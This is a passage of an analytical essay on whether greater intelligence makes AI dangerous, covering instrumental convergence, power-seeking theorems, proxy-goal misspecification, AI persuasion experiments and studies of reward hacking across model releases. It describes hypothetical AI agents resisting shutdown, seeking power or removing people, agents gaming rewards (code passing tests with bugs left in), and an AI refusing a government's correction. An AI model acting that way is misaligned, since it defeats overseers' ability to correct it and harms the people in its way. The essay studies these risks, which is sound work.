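More intelligent people are not kinder on average, so even a model that inherited this pattern would not become kinder as it became more intelligent. It might commit fewer crimes, as more intelligent people do, but only if it also had their reasons for avoiding crime.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models have better morals. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite recent studies in which more capable current models agreed more closely with human moral judgements. They think this is largely due to deliberate effort, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They add that capable models without such training do not show the same alignment.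 If so, the correlation comes from developers' choices and could vanish if competition led them to spend less on safety. Myers and Everett's own experiments were about people's opinions and did not test this explanation.

Agreement with human moral judgements is also a limited test of values, since a fraudster can get full marks in an ethics exam. Such a test measures something closer to capability than to propensity, so a more intelligent model should score higher even if its conduct has not improved.

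### What the public expects of intelligent machines

Myers and Everett asked whether ordinary people think intelligence makes machines moral. In nine studies, 3,895 participants recruited in Britain read descriptions of imaginary AI systems, or in some studies of a man called Tom, and rated them on scales from 1 to 7. Myers and Everett did not observe any real AI systems, so the results are evidence about people's beliefs, not about how AI systems behave.

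In an early study by Myers and Everett, half of the participants read that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence, and the other half read that experts thought it would not do so in the near future. On average, the first group rated how moral AI would be at 3.20, and the second group rated it at 2.57. Even the first group expected AI to be less moral than the average human.

It is reasonable to expect that a more intelligent machine might know more about morality, so later studies separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to be fair. They also defined intelligence as Bostrom does, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. In one study, 362 people rated either a man named Tom or a system called OmegaAI, first with very low intelligence and then with extremely high intelligence after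 a breakthrough. The table shows roughly how much the average ratings changed.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

People expected greater intelligence to improve motives as well as understanding, and they expected this more of OmegaAI than of Tom. The small rise in trust in Tom could be due to chance, and the evidence that people saw a more intelligent OmegaAI as less dangerous is weak. In another study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what a jump in intelligence would change. These participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more trustworthy and also more dangerous. Many people apparently believe that an intelligent agent is more likely to mean well but could do more damage if it doesn't.

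Myers and Everett think it is a mistake to infer good motives from good behavior, even if capable models do behave better today. In their view, training produces compliance with human preferences, and the evidence does not show that a model has real concern for human welfare. Their warning is fair, but for safety, whether a system cares matters less than whether it keeps behaving well in situations its developers did not foresee.

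The participants' expectations about Tom's motives are easier to check, and the large studies of personality do not support them.

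## Can intelligence be dangerous whatever the values?

Even if intelligence does not bring good values with it, that does not establish the sufficiency claim, which requires high intelligence to be dangerous even in agents with sound values. Two arguments come close to showing this. The first is that agents with almost any goal have reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. The second is that a slightly wrong goal does more harm the more effectively an agent pursues it. Neither argument depends on the agent wishing anyone harm.

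### Why different goals might call for the same means

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro both argued that we can predict some of what a superintelligent agent would do without knowing its final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, explains their reasoning with an imaginary machine called Sia. Suppose Sia's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. If someone destroys it, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to survive. Like Häggström's paperclip machine, it has a reason to keep its present goal. Better reasoning and more computers would produce more digits, so it also has reasons to improve itself and acquire resources.

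Most of this reasoning would be the same if Sia wanted to paint a company's logo on the Moon. The claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. Sia would have reasons to remove people even without hating them, because they could try to switch Sia off and the matter in their bodies could become part of a computer. Bostrom concluded that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster from which humanity never recovers.

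The example works partly because there is always another digit of π. Gallow also imagines a Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning its own mind would only delay the delivery.

### A mathematical version

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues turn part of the argument into theorems. They describe the world as a finite set of states. An agent's actions move the world from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. They represent a highly intelligent agent by an optimal policy, which is the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

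Their proof depends on counting reward functions. For example, suppose a robot can accept shutdown and stay off forever, or stay on and settle permanently in room A or room B. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the robot cares only about its long-run average reward. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, and a different reward for every state, being off would be best in only 1% of the orders.

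The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for being in room A produces one that makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore best for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as shutdown is. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Death leads to a single "game over" state, whereas survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

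They also define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.5 once it is off, 0.67 if it can still choose between two rooms, and 0.99 if it can choose among 99.

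The theorems have demanding assumptions. The agent must act optimally, the number of states must be finite, and the options opened up by one choice must include a copy of those opened up by the other. Turner and colleagues admit that even superhuman AI systems rarely act optimally, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems learn through training. Turner and colleagues also suggest, but do not prove, that agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

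### How much follows for real agents?

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Some people reply that gaining power would cost a superintelligent machine very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so these people are already assuming something about the machine's values.

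Gallow then asks what Sia would choose if its desires were completely random. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is survival. Across a series of decisions, he finds that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later.

A simple case shows the bias towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between outcomes a and b, but can first either keep its present desires or adopt new ones that would make it certain to choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it can have whichever outcome it prefers. Sia might also care about the change itself, so getting a with new desires counts as a third outcome. If all three are equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will keep its desires two times in three.

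A bias towards having more choices can make an agent less likely to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with Russian roulette, because only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent with random desires would therefore probably risk its life.

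*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges even the claim that rational agents protect their goals, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may show that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, but it doesn't show that it's likely. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of π still has that goal when it decides whether to change it, and can predict that the change would mean fewer digits.

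Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that predictions of catastrophe require the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

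Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his values for these two outcomes were swapped, he would be a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder as possible outcomes, most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he nearly became one, because his upbringing made some values far more likely than others. Training could do the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

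In another of Thorstad's examples, designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would make AI safety implausibly easy. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as it treats being off. But then the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do, which also casts doubt on the original result about shutdown.

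These objections are convincing against the idea that we can predict catastrophe without knowing anything about an agent's goals. They are weaker when we know something about those goals. If a company trains a system to maximise profit, the system's goal is not random, and shutdown would interfere with it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the convergence argument and concludes that it predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power would have little to fear from retaliation, so its own values would be the main restraint.

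### Pursuing a target that leaves something out

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when people make a good measure a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. For example, exam results may show fairly well how much children have learned until schools that want higher results start teaching little except how to pass exams.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a target that includes only some of them. All the features compete for the same limited resources, and the machine keeps pushing the target as high as it can. The target doesn't reward harm to the omitted features, but it gives the machine no reason to save resources for them.

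In the paper's example, a company that runs a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D. Because users have limited attention, A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the company tells the system to maximise A + B.

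Suppose A and B start at 1, and C and D start at 7. The system raises A and B equally, which lowers C and D equally.

| Strength of optimisation | A and B, each | C and D, each | Target (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Weak | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first because the company has neglected revenue and engagement. At the start, adding one unit to the target takes only about a seventh of a unit from diversity and well-being. By the time A and B reach 7, adding another unit would take about seven. Gaining the last 0.14 units of the target removes two units of diversity and well-being.

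A system too weak to get past the middle row would look well designed and would do good. A more capable system with the same target would leave the company worse off than having no system at all. Anyone watching only the target would see steady improvement as capability increased. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a similar experimental finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often scored higher on the target they were given and lower on what their designers wanted.

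Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every feature the target omits ends at its lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. Here C and D can't fall below zero, so the true value drops only from 16 to 14.1. If an omitted feature can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for the loss, the true value eventually falls without limit. They also show that people can do better by updating the target as the world changes, or by using a target that accounts for the whole state of the world.

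### How wrong does the target have to be?

Leaving out half of what matters is a large mistake, so the example does not show that a slightly wrong target is dangerous. Suppose instead that the company includes diversity and well-being but gives them too little weight, so that the target is A + B + w × (C + D). A system that maximises this target produces a true value of

20 × (1 + w) / √(2 × (1 + w²))

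Maximum optimisation raises the value from 16 to 20 with the correct weight of 1, and to 19 with a weight of one half. It leaves the company worse off than at the start only if the weight is less than one seventh. In this example, then, a target can be quite wrong without making a powerful system harmful.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism, pointing out that a machine that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to give far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm.

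Some small errors do have severe effects, however. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens when designers reward a useful step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that an agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal but must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the designers also give it just 5 points for each step it holds money, which it needs to reach the goal, it earns the most by holding the money forever and never reaching the goal.

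This kind of mistake connects the two arguments. Money and other resources are useful for many goals, so designers may be tempted to reward an agent for acquiring them. The agent may then seek resources for their own sake, even if instrumental convergence would not have led it to.

### What part values play

Values matter in both arguments. Instrumental convergence leads to disaster only if more power would keep serving the agent's goal and the agent gives too little weight to the people in its way. The milk-delivery machine doesn't meet the first condition, and a machine with Thorstad's scruples doesn't meet the second. The proxy model requires a target that omits or badly underweights something important. If the company had asked for A + B + C + D, the system would have stopped at 20, and a more intelligent version would have reached the same point sooner.

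The arguments therefore suggest that high intelligence is dangerous under many imperfect goals, perhaps most, but not under all goals. If having sound values includes taking reasonable care and respecting legitimate limits, a machine that fights off shutdown or ruins a community to sell advertisements does not have them. The multiplier claim still holds, but only if "flawed values" includes goals that are merely incomplete or have no limit.

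That is a large concession, because such goals can look admirable. Thorstad quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to test treatments. The system's goal is good, but it gives no weight to consent or to the suffering it causes.

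Thorstad replies that this picture of how machines receive their goals is outdated. He gave the language model GPT-4o the same task and asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a modern model can understand what an instruction leaves out. Like any test of moral judgement, though, it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do during a long task in which harmful shortcuts were available.

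The proxy model also shows why it is hard to certify an agent's values once and for all. With the same target, the recommendation system does good at moderate strength and harm at maximum strength. Developers who tested only the weaker version might reasonably conclude that the target was fine.

### Intelligence without agency

Some critics think such fears confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that the two seem connected only because of how humans evolved. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise within their groups and have more offspring, and natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they need not have such instincts, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

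LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans are also intelligent but live mostly alone. Among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent. These comparisons are brief and informal, but they count against the idea that intelligence by itself produces a desire to rule.

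They don't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on any such desire. The π machine has no survival instinct. It avoids destruction because destruction would stop the calculation, and people gave it its goal, as LeCun and Zador recommend. To answer the argument, LeCun and Zador would have to show that people will choose goals that more power wouldn't help achieve, or will build in strong enough limits. They mention the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, but they don't explain how engineers could make a real system follow it.

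A more radical answer is to build intelligent systems that pursue no goals at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They warn that leading AI companies are concentrating on agents that plan and act by themselves, and that current training methods could give such agents aims, including self-preservation, that conflict with human interests. Their proposed system, "Scientist AI", is meant to be trustworthy and safe by design. It could help researchers make discoveries, including in AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for other people's agents, for example by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm so that people can block dangerous actions.

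If such a system is possible, it is a counterexample to the broadest version of the sufficiency claim. It could explain and predict the world better than any human and still have no reason to resist shutdown, because it would not be trying to achieve anything. However, it would be safe because it lacked agency, not because it had good values.

### From answers to actions

A system that only answers questions may soon become part of one that acts. A user could write a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the step that would most increase a bank balance, carries out the answer and reports the result back. Together, the program and the system would form an agent, as in Armstrong's oracle example. If the user cares only about the money, this agent will have the same incomplete goal as the machines in the proxy model.

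Developers could make this harder by having the system refuse certain questions or by limiting who can use it and how often. But those measures control people's access to the system's intelligence, which suggests that the intelligence would be dangerous if certain people could use it. LeCun and Zador accept much of this. They think AI will almost certainly be used in weapons, and that if armies of robots ever fight a world war, people will be giving the orders.

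Using the system as a guardrail has a related weakness, because someone has to decide which harms it looks for and how much risk it allows. If that person forgets to include damage to community well-being, for example, the guardrail could let the recommendation system continue to the last row of the table.

People can also do harm with good answers without automating anything. Suppose a hospital manager asks how to shorten the official waiting list as quickly as possible. The fastest way may be to stop adding patients to it. The system has no goal here, but the manager's question contains a bad target, and a more capable system will find a more effective way to hit it. A government considering an invasion might likewise ask how likely it is to win. An honest and accurate answer of 90% could lead it to start a war that a more doubtful adviser would have prevented.

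## Does superior intelligence turn into power over others?

A machine that resists shutdown or pursues a bad goal can do great harm only if it has power. Arguments that intelligence is dangerous therefore depend on the assumption that intelligence leads to power. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do.

### The gorilla problem

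Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. If intelligence gave humans power over other species, we may be unable to keep power over machines more intelligent than ourselves. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent machines for decades, also argues from human dominance over other animals. Humans have no claws or armour, but their intelligence let them invent spears and eventually nuclear weapons. He and Nate Soares restated the argument in a 2025 book, in which they claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

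A machine could be worse than people at some things and still overpower them. One objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By the same reasoning, we couldn't say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.

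The comparison with gorillas is weaker as a prediction about AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because technology, culture and economic life may explain human dominance better than intelligence does. People can also design AI systems, test them and decide what they have access to, none of which gorillas did with humans.

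### Speed, copying and coordination

AI systems could have advantages over people other than intelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) lists three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom described. A speed superintelligence is like a faster human, and a collective one is like a group of humans. Only the third form, a quality superintelligence, which can do things that humans can't, clearly requires better reasoning.

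Suppose an AI system is as good at programming as an average professional. If it works 50 times as fast and a company runs 1,000 copies, the company has the equivalent of up to 50,000 extra programmers. The true gain would be smaller, because the copies would make the same mistakes and sometimes have to wait for one another. Even so, the company would gain a great deal of power from a system no more intelligent than its staff.

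Coordination could add to this advantage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that people can only share ideas as fast as they can speak or write, which limits what groups can do. AI systems can also draw on more knowledge than any one person has. The paper suggests that a system trained to imitate humans might surpass them simply by copying itself.

Speed and copying depend on computers, which people own and can ration. If a thousand copies of a mediocre model caused a disaster, it would be partly because of how much computing power someone gave them. The disaster would therefore be weak evidence for the sufficiency claim, which is about intelligence. In practice, though, intelligence and computing power are hard to separate, because companies have more reason to run thousands of copies of a capable model than of a useless one.

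### Culture and cooperation

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) sets out the standard view that general intelligence explains human dominance. It estimates that the human population was perhaps a few hundred thousand 70 millennia ago and is over eight billion today. But people then probably had brains much like ours. If so, most of the growth since must come from something other than a change in our brains.

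The leading candidate is accumulated culture, the tools, farming methods and scientific knowledge that each generation inherits and that no individual could have worked out alone. *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) describes culture as information that the group gives to each person, and suggests that it may account for much of the difference between human intelligence and that of other primates. Cooperation matters too. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), humans have been more successful than any other species at achieving together what individuals can't achieve alone.

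Culture and intelligence probably work together to produce human power, as genes and diet work together to cause the disease PKU. Human intelligence has changed little over the past 70,000 years, so differences in human power over that time look entirely cultural. But chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture and have accumulated very little, so some level of intelligence seems necessary for knowledge to accumulate at all.

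This explanation is less reassuring about AI than it may seem. A lone human raised by gorillas would have little power over them, because he would start from nothing. A language model starts with much of what humanity has written down, but it lacks other things that culture gives people, such as property, legal rights and the trust of colleagues. Whether it gets them depends largely on what people allow, at least at first.

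### Do the cleverest people lead?

The most intelligent people often aren't in charge, which suggests that intelligence doesn't reliably lead to power. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tests a theory of why. According to the theory, people want a leader who is cleverer than they are but not too clever for them to understand, and people more intelligent than the leader may challenge that leader.

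In a simple version, a leader's potential influence is the share of the group who can follow the leader minus the share who are more intelligent. People can follow a leader who is up to 15 IQ points above them. If IQ in the group follows a normal curve, the result is:

| Leader's IQ compared with the group average | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Difference (percentage points) |
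|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 18 points above | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 30 points above | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 45 points above | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

Leaders have the most influence when their IQ is about 18 points above their group's average. Antonakis and colleagues estimated that the subordinates of the managers they studied had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected the best-rated managers to have an IQ of about 124.

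A total of 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated 379 mid-level managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Only 171 of the managers took an intelligence test. Ratings of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and had started to fall by an IQ of 128. The difference between the predicted and observed peaks could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that ratings rise with intelligence is stronger than the evidence that they fall at the highest scores. The tested managers had an average IQ of about 111, and if their scores followed a normal curve, only about 10 to 15 of them scored above 128. The ratings also measure how people saw the managers rather than how well the managers did their jobs, a difference that Antonakis and colleagues stress. They cite research on American presidents in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance,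 even though the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins. Intelligence may therefore help people use power more than it helps them win it. The pattern may differ at the top of business, where people in the top 1% for intelligence are overrepresented among the heads of the largest American companies.

We can't infer much from this about a machine far more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky would say that the differences among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. The theory also assumes that very clever leaders can't simplify their message without seeming condescending to some people or unsophisticated to others. A manager has to address a whole department at once, but an AI system can talk to people separately and tailor its explanation to each of them.

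### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI systems will become much more capable, but deny that this must make them powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. They argue that people can limit the power a capable system gains by restricting what it may do and which other systems it can reach. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools, and reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species.

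They also think capability takes time to affect the world. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Even an impressive model can lead to little adoption. In a presentation, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

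Some goals are also hard to reach by thinking alone. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. A machine that could design it instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight. It might also shorten the testing by choosing better experiments, but finding out whether the drug causes long-term harm would still take years. Chance sets another limit. If an election is close enough for the weather to decide it, nobody can reliably predict the result months in advance.

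Russell doubts that people could keep control of a highly capable machine by restricting it. He says we could no more "just switch it off" than beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But the comparison holds only if people and machines face the same constraints. In Go, both players can place a stone on almost any empty point, whereas an AI system begins with only the tools and permissions that people give it.

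People may choose not to use this control, which is the weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. A company that checks everything its AI system does will work more slowly than a rival that doesn't. Competition could therefore lead companies to give capable AI systems power, even if no system ever seized it.

### Persuasion as a test

Persuasion is a useful test because it works directly on people, whose consent is one of the main limits on power. If Russell and Yudkowsky are right, we should expect AI to surpass even the best human persuaders. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If power depends on access and consent, even a very persuasive system should have limited effects unless people give it their time and attention.

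*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or a leading AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the effects with those of a chat unrelated to politics.

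| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated individual results for 275 human persuaders, and none did better than the AI's average.

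Much of the advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

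So the AI's lead over the best humans came mostly from volume, one of the advantages other than intelligence. But matching coached champions at human speed already takes considerable skill. Producing dozens of relevant claims in an instant also requires knowledge, so the experiment doesn't completely separate speed from ability.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation on another subject, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but giving away part of a small bonus does little harm to one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has therefore not yet been tested on actions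 that go seriously against people's interests.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

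The results support Russell and Yudkowsky on skill, because AI beat experts who had money, preparation and practice. It is less clear what the results show about power. Researchers paid the participants to have these conversations, while a political campaign has to find people willing to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. But a campaign could run millions of conversations at once and repeat them before an election. Nobody knows whether repetition would keep the effect from fading.

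Persuasive AI could also give power to the people who build or use it, even if it does exactly what they ask and gains no power for itself. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could strengthen companies, campaigns and governments that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could influence debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

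### Power through an obedient AI

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that an AI system that perfectly obeys its operators could still cause a catastrophe. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) summarises his argument that such a system, if far more intelligent than any human, would give whoever controlled it nearly absolute power. That could lead to a lasting totalitarian state or a military disaster. The operator's values matter here rather than the system's, and malevolent people may be especially likely to seek that position.

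Friederich thinks someone would almost certainly abuse such power eventually. If each person who controlled the system had a hypothetical 5% chance of abusing it catastrophically, the chance that at least one of 20 such people would do so would be about 64%. Choosing a good first operator would not be enough, because the power would pass to others.

As with other kinds of misuse, the argument fits the multiplier claim if we count the operator and the machine as one agent. Even considered alone, a machine that would help a dictator imprison his opponents is not an example of intelligence that is dangerous despite sound values. It follows instructions, but it lacks sound values because it takes no care to avoid harming anyone except its operator.

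Friederich also assumes that superior intelligence would bring nearly absolute power, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. If several governments and companies had systems of similar ability, each could limit what the others did. The danger is greatest if one group has a large lead, or if its system can act without help from anyone who might refuse.

He proposes instead that democracies develop AI as a project shared across generations, with systems that belong to democratic institutions and don't simply obey their operators. He compares this arrangement to institutions such as a constitutional court. Such a system could refuse to help a president who wanted to cancel elections. It could also refuse a legitimate government trying to correct a fault in the system, and people would then have to rely on the AI's own values.

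## Do more capable AI models behave worse?

Relying on an AI system's own values would be less worrying if those values improved, or at least held steady, as systems became more capable. Researchers have tested this by comparing the behavior of models of different ability. A clean test would change only a model's capability, and the experiments that come closest use systems far simpler than today's language models.

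### Flawed rewards and larger agents

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more frequent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They wrote nine rewards that each differed from their true objective, trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, and scored the networks on the true objective. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest.

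For five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned more reward but did worse on the true objective. In four of those five cases, the change came suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge their car onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger agents learned to stop the car so that it never merged. As an invented example, 20 cars all travelling at 25 metres per second average 25. If one stops, so that its commute never ends, and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5.

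Whether larger agents did worse seems to have depended on the kind of flaw in the reward. Four of the rewards contained the right considerations with the wrong weights, and only one of these made larger agents do worse. The other five replaced a consideration, ignored one or measured it on only part of the road network, and four of them made larger agents do worse. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern fits the earlier example of the recommendation system, which could tolerate quite inaccurate weights. However, in the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused a decline when an agent trained for long enough, though not as networks grew.

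These experiments support one half of the multiplier claim, that capability increases the harm from a flawed target. Pan and colleagues held the flawed target constant, and more capable agents often did more damage. The results can't establish the other half, that capability adds no harm when the target is sound. They also don't bear on the correlation claim, because the researchers chose the targets themselves.

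### Do newer language models cheat more?

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a language model asked to fix a bug might write code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. Several teams have recently measured how often models do this, and their results conflict.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of tasks for AI agents and found that reward hacking generally increased from one model release to the next, until the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The largest increase was on a set of programming tasks. Among 49 tasks that all the compared models had appeared to pass, Claude Opus 4.7 had cheated on 12 and the later Claude Fable 5 on 36. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the runs differed in whether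 a model could access the internet or a project's history of changes, where it might find the answer. The paper therefore treats the rise as a description of what happened across releases, not as a property of the models.

*SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend. It gives coding agents one set of tests they can see, keeps another set hidden, and treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, though even the best had some. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the weaker ones fell behind on the hidden tests. A weak model could produce that result without trying to cheat, just by writing fragile code. The gap therefore partly measures skill, and we should expect it to shrink as skill improves.

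*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the more capable ones cheated less. On problems with ambiguous instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate, but there were only nine such problems, compared with 145 clear ones. Models tended to cheat less on benchmarks they could solve, so the paper can't rule out that cheating has merely moved to harder tasks than those it used.

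### Finding a shortcut and taking it

Part of the conflict arises because a rate of cheating combines two things:

Rate of cheating = chance of finding a shortcut × chance of taking a shortcut once found

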